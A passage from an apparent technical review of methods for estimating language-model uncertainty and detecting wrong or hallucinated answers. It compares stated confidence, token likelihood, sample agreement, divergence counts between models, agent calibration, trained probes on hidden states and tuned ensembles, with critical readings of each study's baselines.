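RLCR alone raised the AUROC on these benchmarks, from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics, so the clustering slows learning but doesn't prevent it. CalibSFT improved all five reinforcement methods on both sets and slightly raised their average accuracy. But the training used only mathematics problems, and the gain in AUROC fell from about 0.07 on mathematics to 0.03 on the other questions. CalibSFT alone lowered the AUROC on those other questions, though it nearly halved the calibration error. An AUROC of 0.71 after two stages of training is still modest for factual questions, and none of these results compare stated confidence with the likelihood of the same answers.

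### Choosing between stated confidence and likelihood

For short answers from a model that provides token probabilities, likelihood is a better baseline than stated confidence. It ranked answers better in Kim and Kang's test after the original prompt and in most of the tests on GPT-3. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), token probability also ranked answers better than confidence expressed in words on every dataset when results were averaged over five models. Likelihood takes no extra computation and rarely gives two answers the same score. These test results come largely from older or smaller models. Stated confidence improved from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest models of 2026.

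Stated confidence is the natural baseline when a service returns only text, since the alternative is to pay for several samples. It is also the safer choice when the prompt that produced an answer is no longer available. Kim and Kang tested this with answers that the models had written under a different prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on these answers. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.57 when computed after the question alone and 0.78 when computed with the original prompt. The TruthfulQA results suggest that stated confidence can also catch some popular misconceptions that a model repeats in every sample.

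Translation is another candidate, because most sentences have many acceptable wordings. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked two models about each word of translations from English into five languages, and compared the replies with errors marked by people. For Llama 3 70B, confidence labels such as "fairly certain" had an average F1 score of 0.17 for finding wrong tokens, against 0.12 for token probability and 0.13 for entropy. For Aya 23, the same labels scored 0.10, below both token probability and entropy. All these scores are low, and stated confidence is no longer a low-compute baseline here, because the method needs a separate call for every word, or 30 calls for a 30-word sentence.

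## Reasoning models and agents

Most of the experiments so far scored answers that a model gave without reasoning first. A reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and agents take actions over many steps. Sequence likelihood did well on short answers, but in these settings the answer is only a small part of what the model writes.

### What likelihood measures after a chain of thought

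Call the question $x$, the reasoning $r$ and the final answer $a$. The likelihood of the whole text has two factors:

$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The reasoning usually contributes far more to the sequence likelihood than the answer does. If the reasoning has 2,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, it adds 211 to the negative log-likelihood. The answer adds 0.01 if its probability is 0.99 and 1.6 if it is 0.2. Twenty more tokens of reasoning would add 2.1, which is more than the difference between a near-certain answer and a doubtful one. Length normalization removes the penalty on long chains, but it also divides the answer's contribution by about 2,000.

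Scoring only the answer tokens, $P(a \mid x, r)$, can give a wrong answer a high probability because the score is conditioned on the model's reasoning, including any errors in it. If a model miscalculates 17 × 24 as 398 and then copies that number into its answer, the answer can have a probability near 1. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, the probability of GPT-3's result tokens was worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when the model reasoned first.

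The quantity that corresponds to the likelihood of a short answer is a sum over every chain the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Aichberger and colleagues' argument for the greedy likelihood applies to the probability that a reasoning model reaches a given answer, but a single run doesn't reveal this probability. The share of samples that reach the same answer estimates it, which makes agreement among samples a natural score for reasoning models. However, each sample requires another full chain of reasoning.

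### Counting disagreements between models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, looked for a better score that needs only one reasoning chain. They started from an earlier method that picks out the reasoning tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. When they replaced each probability with the average for the whole text, the mean AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.67 and calibration improved. The number of selected tokens seemed to matter more than their probabilities.

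Their own score counts the tokens at which two models strongly disagree. A second, usually smaller model reads the same text, and at each position a program compares the two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If one model gives "plus" a probability of 0.9 and "minus" 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 when the other model gives the reverse and 0.09 when it gives 0.6 and 0.4. A token counts as divergent if its divergence is above a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.50 and 0.85 for each model family using 100 training problems.

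The confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 with each divergent token, down to 0.05 at ten or more. A second version raises the mean token probability of the text to the power $m + 4$, where $m$ is the number of divergent tokens.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which they told to reason step by step through four sets of mathematics problems. All the scores rated the same texts. The likelihood baseline was the length-normalized likelihood of the whole text, and the stated confidence was a rating from 0 to 10 that the model gave afterwards. These are AUROCs averaged over the eight models:

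| | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized likelihood | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Divergent tokens | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Divergent tokens with mean probability | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The count clearly beats normalized likelihood on the two easier sets but loses to it on the two harder ones. Combining the two beats either one alone on all four sets, so token probabilities carry information that the count lacks, despite what the paper's title suggests.

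Likelihood and stated confidence have nearly the same mean overall, but their relative performance varies greatly between model families. Likelihood averages 0.75 and stated confidence 0.64 for the three Qwen3 models, compared with 0.74 and 0.84 for the two Gemma 3 models. A study of only one family could have found either baseline stronger, depending on the family.

Length may partly explain why the count of divergent tokens predicts accuracy, since a longer text has more places where two models can differ. With Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500, accuracy fell from at least 97% for texts with no divergent tokens to below 30% for texts with eleven or more. When Li and colleagues divided the count by length, accuracy still fell as the ratio rose, to about 50% in the highest tenth. The count therefore measures more than length, but the baselines didn't include length alone, so it is unclear how much the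 count adds.

### The gain on identical texts

The paper's main claim is about calibration. Averaged over all models and problem sets, the expected calibration error was 0.13 for both versions of the count, 0.39 for normalized likelihood and 0.35 for stated confidence. But these errors come from samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where a constant confidence of 0.5 would have zero error.

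Balancing the sample also distorts the baselines' errors. For Qwen2.5 32B on MATH-500, the reported error of normalized likelihood is 0.44, which implies an average confidence of about 0.94. The model gets 82% of these problems right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in ordinary use would be closer to 0.12. On AIME 2025, where it gets 12% right, the gap would be about 0.8. The researchers also didn't apply temperature scaling to the baselines, but neither this nor the balancing distorts the AUROCs.

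A further test covers models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Two small Qwen2.5 models read the text and supply both distributions. Li and colleagues asked three stronger models for an answer and a confidence in one reply, then rescored the same replies with the count. They also raised the stated confidence to a power that grows with the count. The table averages four sets of contest problems:

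| | Stated confidence | Count | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 30B, AUROC | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B, AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 30B, calibration error | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Stated confidence alone detects wrong answers better than the count does on all three models, and adding the count raises the AUROC by at most 0.04. An AUROC above 0.8 is also much better than stated confidence achieved in most tests on older models.

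However, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 57.5% of the problems right with an ordinary reasoning prompt but 51.5% when it also had to state its confidence in the same reply. Qwen3 30B showed no such drop.

### Which services return token probabilities

Developers often cannot compute likelihood for commercial reasoning models because they cannot get token probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the settings that request token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot get token probabilities from those two models. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the company's reasoning models have lacked token probabilities since o1-preview.

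Turning reasoning off doesn't solve the problem, because the model may then give a different answer than it would with reasoning on. A developer could instead pass the finished answer to a model with reasoning off and read P(True) from a single token, but that measures a judgment of the answer rather than the likelihood of producing it.

OpenAI's guide also tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on. Developers can still sample several answers, but they can't tune the temperature on held-out questions the way some studies of semantic entropy did.

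The evidence for Google's models comes from user posts on the company's forum. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message stating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support token probabilities, although the same request had worked until that day. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that these two models return none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. A detector that depends on token probabilities can therefore stop working when a provider changes its service.

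### How many chains to sample

When token probabilities are unavailable, the simple options are to ask the model for its confidence, draw more samples, or do both. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences and the humanities, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Each sample could be up to 60,000 tokens long.

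The researchers drew ten samples per question, each with a stated confidence, and repeatedly picked 2, 5 or 8 of them at random. They graded the majority answer and broke ties at random. Agreement is the share of picked samples that give this answer. The combined score is the average of agreement and the mean confidence stated by those samples. If two samples agree and state confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2, or 0.93. If they disagree and the chosen one states 0.9, it is (0.5 + 0.9)/2, or 0.70.

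These are the AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks:

| | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 5 samples | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 5 samples | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
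| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Outside mathematics, agreement needs about five samples to match one stated confidence. Earlier, Xiong and colleagues found that on GSM8K, agreement among five reasoned answers from GPT-3.5 performed far better than stated confidence. On the same benchmark, the two methods are nearly equal for the three reasoning models, at 0.682 for agreement among five answers and 0.687 for one stated confidence.

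Del and colleagues write that agreement among up to eight samples does not overtake stated confidence, even when they average the stated confidences over the same samples. This is true on average across tasks, but not for every task. On law questions, agreement among eight samples has an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for the averaged confidence.

The second sample gives the largest gain when used in the combined score, adding 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other two groups. The next three samples together add 0.026 in mathematics and about 0.014 elsewhere, and the three after that add 0.016 and about 0.005. Two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either signal alone in every group. Nearly any weighting of the two signals works about as well as the plain average.

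Ties in the agreement score probably explain much of this pattern. With two samples, agreement has only two possible values, so many answers get the same score, and the stated confidences can rank them. When the two samples disagree, one is chosen at random, so accuracy is the same on average as with one sample, and the gain from the second sample doesn't come from better answers. With five or eight samples, the majority vote can correct some mistakes, so those AUROCs are computed over a different set of errors.

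The large gain in mathematics may be overstated. One of the three mathematics tasks has only 60 AIME problems, on which gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.576 with a standard deviation of 0.211. Without that task, the gain from the second sample falls from 0.129 to 0.079. The main experiment also used a weaker prompt for the baseline. In a separate comparison on mathematics, its elaborate request for a confidence had an AUROC of 0.694, against 0.732 for a plain request. A better prompt might therefore provide part of the gain without a second sample.

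The experiment included no likelihood score, although all three models have public weights. It also favours agreement in one respect, because the answers are letters or numbers, which a program can compare directly without grouping them by meaning.

### Agents

An agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps would take 500 generations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that repeating a whole run may be impossible if the agent has sent a message or deleted a file. They therefore tested only scores that a single run provides, but they did not test token likelihood.

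At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. One score is the stated probability of success, and another is the product of the confidences in all the actions so far. The baseline is a logistic regression whose only input is the number of the current step.

The evaluation treats each step as a checkpoint and compares its score with the final outcome of the run. The main metric is the expected calibration error over all $n$ checkpoints:

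$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \bar{Y}_m - \bar{R}_m \right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of checkpoints in bin $m$, $\bar{Y}_m$ is the share of them from successful runs, and $\bar{R}_m$ is their mean score. Because checkpoints from one run share an outcome, the researchers resample whole runs to compute confidence intervals. They also report AUROC and the gap between stated and actual success at each step.

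The tasks were HotpotQA, where an agent had up to six steps to look up and answer a question, and ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps. These are the AUROCs over all checkpoints:

| | Stated probability of success | Product of action confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

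On HotpotQA, only the product's lead over the step number remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number does better than stated success with both models. On the same HotpotQA questions, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were so short that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495, and both of the agent's own scores did significantly better.

The step number predicts outcomes well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early, so most late checkpoints come from failures. Any confidence score that falls over time therefore gets a higher AUROC. The product of confidences can only fall or stay level as steps accumulate, just as sequence likelihood does with each token, so part of its AUROC may come from the step count. Llama's stated probability of success rose instead, from roughly 0.6 over the first ten steps to more than 0.8 over the last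 ten, which helps explain why its AUROC was below 0.5. Comparing runs at the same step would show whether either score separates successful runs from failed ones.

The final length of a run is not a fair baseline, because it is known only after the agent has finished. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit. Adding the final length to the regression raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

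The stated probability of success also became more overconfident as runs went on, in all four combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, it was 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. The overall calibration error of 0.125 doesn't show this drift, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Recalibrating all the steps together cut the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

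Multiplying confidences also compounds small errors. In a separate test on chains of four questions, calibration error grew from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain. Mistakes also cluster in the same runs, so multiplying success rates underestimates how many runs are free of mistakes. For Qwen3.5 on ALFWorld, the product of the actual success rates for the first 20 steps is 49%, but 62% of runs completed those steps without a mistake.

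ALFWorld also has a built-in planner that can locate the first mistake in a run by checking whether an action moved the agent further from its goal. The first mistake came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5 and a fifth of the way for Llama. At that step, stated confidence in the action averaged about 0.85 for both models. Only 10% of the Qwen3.5 runs with a mistake and 8% of the Llama ones succeeded.

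## Probes trained on the model's internal states

Most of the scores discussed so far are computed from a model's text or its token probabilities. A trained probe uses the activations inside the network, which may contain information that never reaches the output.

### How to build a probe

A model such as Llama 2 7B passes each token through 32 layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for that token, called a hidden state. To build a probe, researchers choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the answer. They run the model on many questions, store the hidden state at that place for each answer, and have a grader label the answers. They then fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state, most often a logistic regression:

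$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A sum of 2 inside the brackets gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

A probe has about 4,000 weights and is often trained on no more labels than that, so it can fit its training answers by chance. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on answers left out of training. A probe can still pass this test by using a shortcut. For example, if a dataset has many hard questions about chemistry, a probe can do well by detecting the topic, both in training and on new questions from the same dataset.

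### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced an early probe called SAPLMA. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For all but the last topic, they built the sentences from tables and made the false ones by using a value from another row, such as another element's atomic number for hydrogen. They gave the model these sentences as input rather than having it generate them.

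SAPLMA is a small neural network with three layers and about 1.1 million weights. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about one topic. Of the five layers they tried in OPT-6.7B, the 20th worked best. Using that layer, SAPLMA classified 71% of the sentences correctly, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. The average over the five layers was 67%. With Llama 2 7B, the accuracy reached 83%.

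Asking OPT directly, with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, gave 54% accuracy. A classifier of the same design as the probe, trained on the same labels but with sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, also reached 54%. The BERT result suggests that the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. The baseline closest to likelihood compared the probability of each sentence after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that", and was right 56% of the time.

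Azaria and Mitchell expected little from plain likelihood because it depends on a sentence's length and on how common its words are. A true sentence about Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, may well be less probable than a false one about Paris. This problem is serious for isolated statements but matters less in question answering, where the question usually names the subject and only the answer's tokens are scored. A classifier trained on the same labels as SAPLMA could also have corrected for length and word frequency, which are easy to measure, but the main comparison doesn't include such a classifier.

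### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the greedy answer, drew ten samples and computed the discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the cut-off that kept the values within each group closest together. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.8, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.6. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The method needs no graded answers, and it needs the ten samples only during training.

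The probes separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well with the hidden state from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. To check that the probe followed the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell as well, although the probe had not been trained with such passages. The results on BioASQ are less convincing. Many of its questions are yes-or-no questions, which keeps the entropy low, so a probe can do well just by recognising that kind of question.

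Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with probes trained on correctness for detecting wrong answers. On the datasets used for training, the average gap between the two was at most 0.03 in either direction. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes did better for every model, by 0.077 to 0.105 on short answers and by 0.022 to 0.062 on sentence-length answers. One explanation they offer is that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself and is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which is judged from outside. Another is that probes trained on correctness learn which subjects are hard in one dataset, and this doesn't carry over to other datasets.

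Semantic entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy itself, length-normalized entropy and P(True), each of which used ten extra samples. The baselines also included the length-normalized likelihood of a single answer, which takes as little compute as a probe, but the discussion of the results doesn't cover its performance. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would still miss mistakes that a model repeats in every sample.

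### Reading the answer itself

How well probes and simple scores work depends on which tokens they use. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that information about correctness is strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". They located these tokens by prompting a language model, which takes extra computation.

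The experiments covered four models and ten datasets, used greedily decoded answers of any length, and excluded refusals because these are easy to spot. The table shows AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with Mistral first. The simple scores use raw logits. Winobias tests whether a model correctly identifies whom a pronoun refers to when gender stereotypes may suggest the wrong answer.

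| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole answer | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, whole answer | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
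| Probe, last token | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

The best probe beats every other score, but the size of its lead depends on which logit score it is compared with. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probe leads the mean logit of the whole answer by 0.17 but the lowest logit of the exact answer by only 0.04. In mathematics, the same two leads are 0.20 and 0.06. For Mistral, the probe's lead over the lowest logit of the exact answer is larger, at 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.21 in mathematics. None of these scores is sequence likelihood, so the table doesn't show how the probe compares with it.

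On Winobias, the simple scores are hardly better than guessing. A model that follows a stereotype can be confident and wrong, in which case it assigns high token probabilities to the wrong answer. The probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind, so it may have learned which sentences mislead the model. The probe at the end of the question also did well on all three datasets, before the model had generated an answer, so these probes must partly detect how hard the question is.

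### Invented names in long text

The strongest results for probes come from long answers, where likelihood is weakest. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They asked five models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, for long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names and other specifics, searched the web for each one, and labeled it supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels counted as hallucinated.

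These labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 81% of them and flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The linear probe gives each token a probability, and a name's score is the highest probability among its tokens. A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights inserted into the model's layers. Training these adapters changes the hidden states that the probe reads, so this version is closer to fine-tuning a classifier than to probing an existing model.

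These AUROCs are for Llama 3.1 8B first, then Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains requests for factual detail, and HealthBench contains medical conversations. The probes were not trained on examples from HealthBench or MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
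| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

On long text, the linear probe beats the best untrained score by 0.09 to 0.23. Semantic entropy does no better there than perplexity or token entropy, even though it uses extra samples. On TriviaQA, token entropy beats the linear probe for the smaller model. Obeso and colleagues also asked each model whether sentences it had written contained a hallucination, but they left that baseline out of their main comparison.

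Even the best probe makes many mistakes. On LongFact, the LoRA probe for the larger model catches 72% of the invented names when the cut-off is set to flag 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 60 real names and 40 invented ones, it would flag about 29 of the invented names and 6 of the real ones. When the researchers used probes to make models withhold doubtful answers to SimpleQA, the models had to withhold about half of their correct answers to reduce hallucinations meaningfully.

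The probes also worked on text from other models, where a LoRA probe usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. The hidden states then come from the model reading the text, so they can't reveal the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. The probe must be relying partly on the reading model's knowledge of the subject. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text written by larger models, which fits this explanation. Because such a probe partly checks facts, a comparison with an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels would be useful.

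### Giving the simple scores the same labels

The probes in these studies learned from labelled or sampled answers, while the researchers used perplexity, entropy and logits raw. The fairer rival mentioned earlier, a small classifier on likelihood and length fitted to the same labels, could take this form:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 L)$$

Here $S$ is the negative log-likelihood of the answer and $L$ is its length in tokens. If $b_2$ is zero and $b_1$ is positive, the classifier ranks answers the same way as raw likelihood. If likelihood penalizes long answers too much on the labeled data, the fitted $b_2$ is negative. With $b_0 = -1$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = -0.1$, a three-token answer with $S = 1.5$ has a probability of 0.55 of being wrong, and a twelve-token answer with the same $S$ has a probability of 0.33. The classifier could also take the lowest token probability and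 the mean token entropy as inputs. A classifier this small needs far fewer labels than a probe, perhaps a few hundred.

None of the main comparisons above includes such a classifier. Adding one might not close a gap as large as the one on HealthBench, but it would show how much of the gap comes from the hidden states.

A probe can also score better by learning patterns in the labels that have little to do with truth. Obeso and colleagues used the same procedure to label names in long text for both training and testing. It labels a name as hallucinated if a web search finds too little about it, so a probe can improve its score by learning that obscure names tend to get that label. This objection applies less to the results on MATH, because the probes were not trained on labelled mathematics.

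In *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a hallucination detector using only output length did almost as well as one that used three more features and was trained on the same labels, though neither used hidden states. The study tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. Each model described the image, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding, and suggested possible diagnoses. A program marked an output as hallucinated if it reported a finding that was absent or left out one that was present. A logistic model using only length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised it to 0.858. Complexity was measured as the number of findings in the reference labels, which a detector in real use would not know.

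The AUROC of 0.843 for a logistic regression on length alone is puzzling, because length used directly on all the outputs had an AUROC of only 0.782. A logistic regression with one input doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't explain the rise. Perhaps the two figures cover different outputs, since some had no readable confidence. Much of length's success also comes from mixing question types, because yes-or-no questions had short replies and far fewer errors than the other two types. Within a single type, the AUROC of length was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions.

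### A trained combination against raw scores

The mismatch in labels is clearest in work by Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*. Their detector has Mistral 7B write 28 to 30 texts for each question. It computes 31 features from them, including semantic entropy, the similarity of the samples, and agreement with an answer reasoned step by step. A classifier made of many small decision trees then learns to combine the features from graded answers. It had an average AUROC of 0.812 over five runs, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy, the best baseline they list. (The abstract gives a larger gain because it uses the best single run, which came from a different classifier.)

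Bera and colleagues used the single-feature baselines without any training and call this the most honest comparison possible. But one of those baselines, cluster entropy, has an AUROC of 0.281, which is so far below 0.5 that the score separates right from wrong answers fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 0.719, well above that of semantic entropy, and shrink BEACON's lead from 0.217 to 0.093. A modest number of labelled answers would have been enough to show that the score needed reversing.

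The test set also makes the task easier for a trained classifier. It mixes seven datasets whose error rates range from 27% to 85%. A program that ignored the answers and gave each question its dataset's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.78, based on the dataset sizes and error rates that Bera and colleagues list. That is not far below BEACON's AUROC. BEACON isn't told which dataset a question comes from, but its features may reveal this, for example when every answer in a dataset is yes or no. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested BEACON on each dataset separately, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and averaged 0.63. Smaller training sets may account for some of that drop.

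A reduced version of BEACON with four features and five calls to the model reached 0.780, against 0.789 for the full version in the same test. The extra features therefore add little, and most of BEACON's lead over the raw scores probably comes from the training and the mix of datasets.

### Ensembles with tuned weights

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, combined scores in a simpler way in their software library, UQLM. Their ensemble is a weighted average of confidence scores between 0 and 1:

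$$s = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

If the least likely token in an answer has a probability of 0.4 and the agreement among samples is 0.9, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give a combined confidence of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75. Graded answers determine the weights.

The researchers tested the ensemble on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and 15 extra samples per question. They tuned the weights on four fifths of the answers and tested on the rest, rotating the split so that each answer was tested once. The table gives F1 scores for identifying Gemini's correct answers. The single-answer scores were length-normalized likelihood and the probability of the least likely token. The researchers chose the cut-off for each individual score on the same graded answers, so the baselines here also got some benefit from the labels.

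| | CSQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K | AI2-ARC | PopQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-answer score | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Best sampling-based score | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Tuned ensemble | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The ensemble clearly beats the best sampling-based score only on GSM8K, and falls behind it on three of the other five benchmarks. This comparison disadvantages the ensemble, because the best individual score differs between benchmarks and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. By AUROC, the ensemble ranks first or second on four of the six benchmarks. The best single-answer score is within 0.03 of the best sampling-based score on four benchmarks, and it needs none of the 15 samples. The F1 scores look high partly because many answers were right. On SVAMP, where Gemini got 70% right, accepting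 every answer would give an F1 of 0.82.

Bouchard and Chauhan also combined the scores with logistic regression, and the combination did worse than most of the individual scores. Training on labels can therefore produce a weaker baseline than the raw scores, so a fair test of a probe should include both raw likelihood and likelihood fitted to labels.

### New questions and the price of labels

The best practical argument for probes is that labels are often cheap. Public question sets come with reference answers, and a language model can grade thousands of replies for a few dollars. Semantic entropy probes need no grading. Labelled text from one model can also be used to train a probe for another. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on text written by Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC stayed within 0.02 of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. A company that answers similar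 questions every day could grade a few thousand of its answers and use whichever detector works best, whether the gain comes from the hidden states or from the training.

A probe only works if the labelled questions it was trained on resemble the ones users will ask. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between tasks that need different ones. In those cases the probes did no better than scores based on logits, which need no labels.

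Probes also depend on the length of the answers they are trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained only on short TriviaQA answers had an AUROC on long text about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on short answers. Short trivia questions are the easiest to label, but token entropy already had an AUROC of 0.94 on them for the smaller Llama model. Probes gave the largest gains on long text, where labelling required a web search for every name.

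## The OpenHalDet benchmark

Many teams that built probes also ran the comparisons themselves, each with its own models, prompts and baselines. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) instead tests 16 detectors on one shared set of answers. The detectors include trained probes, sampling-based scores and simple scores.

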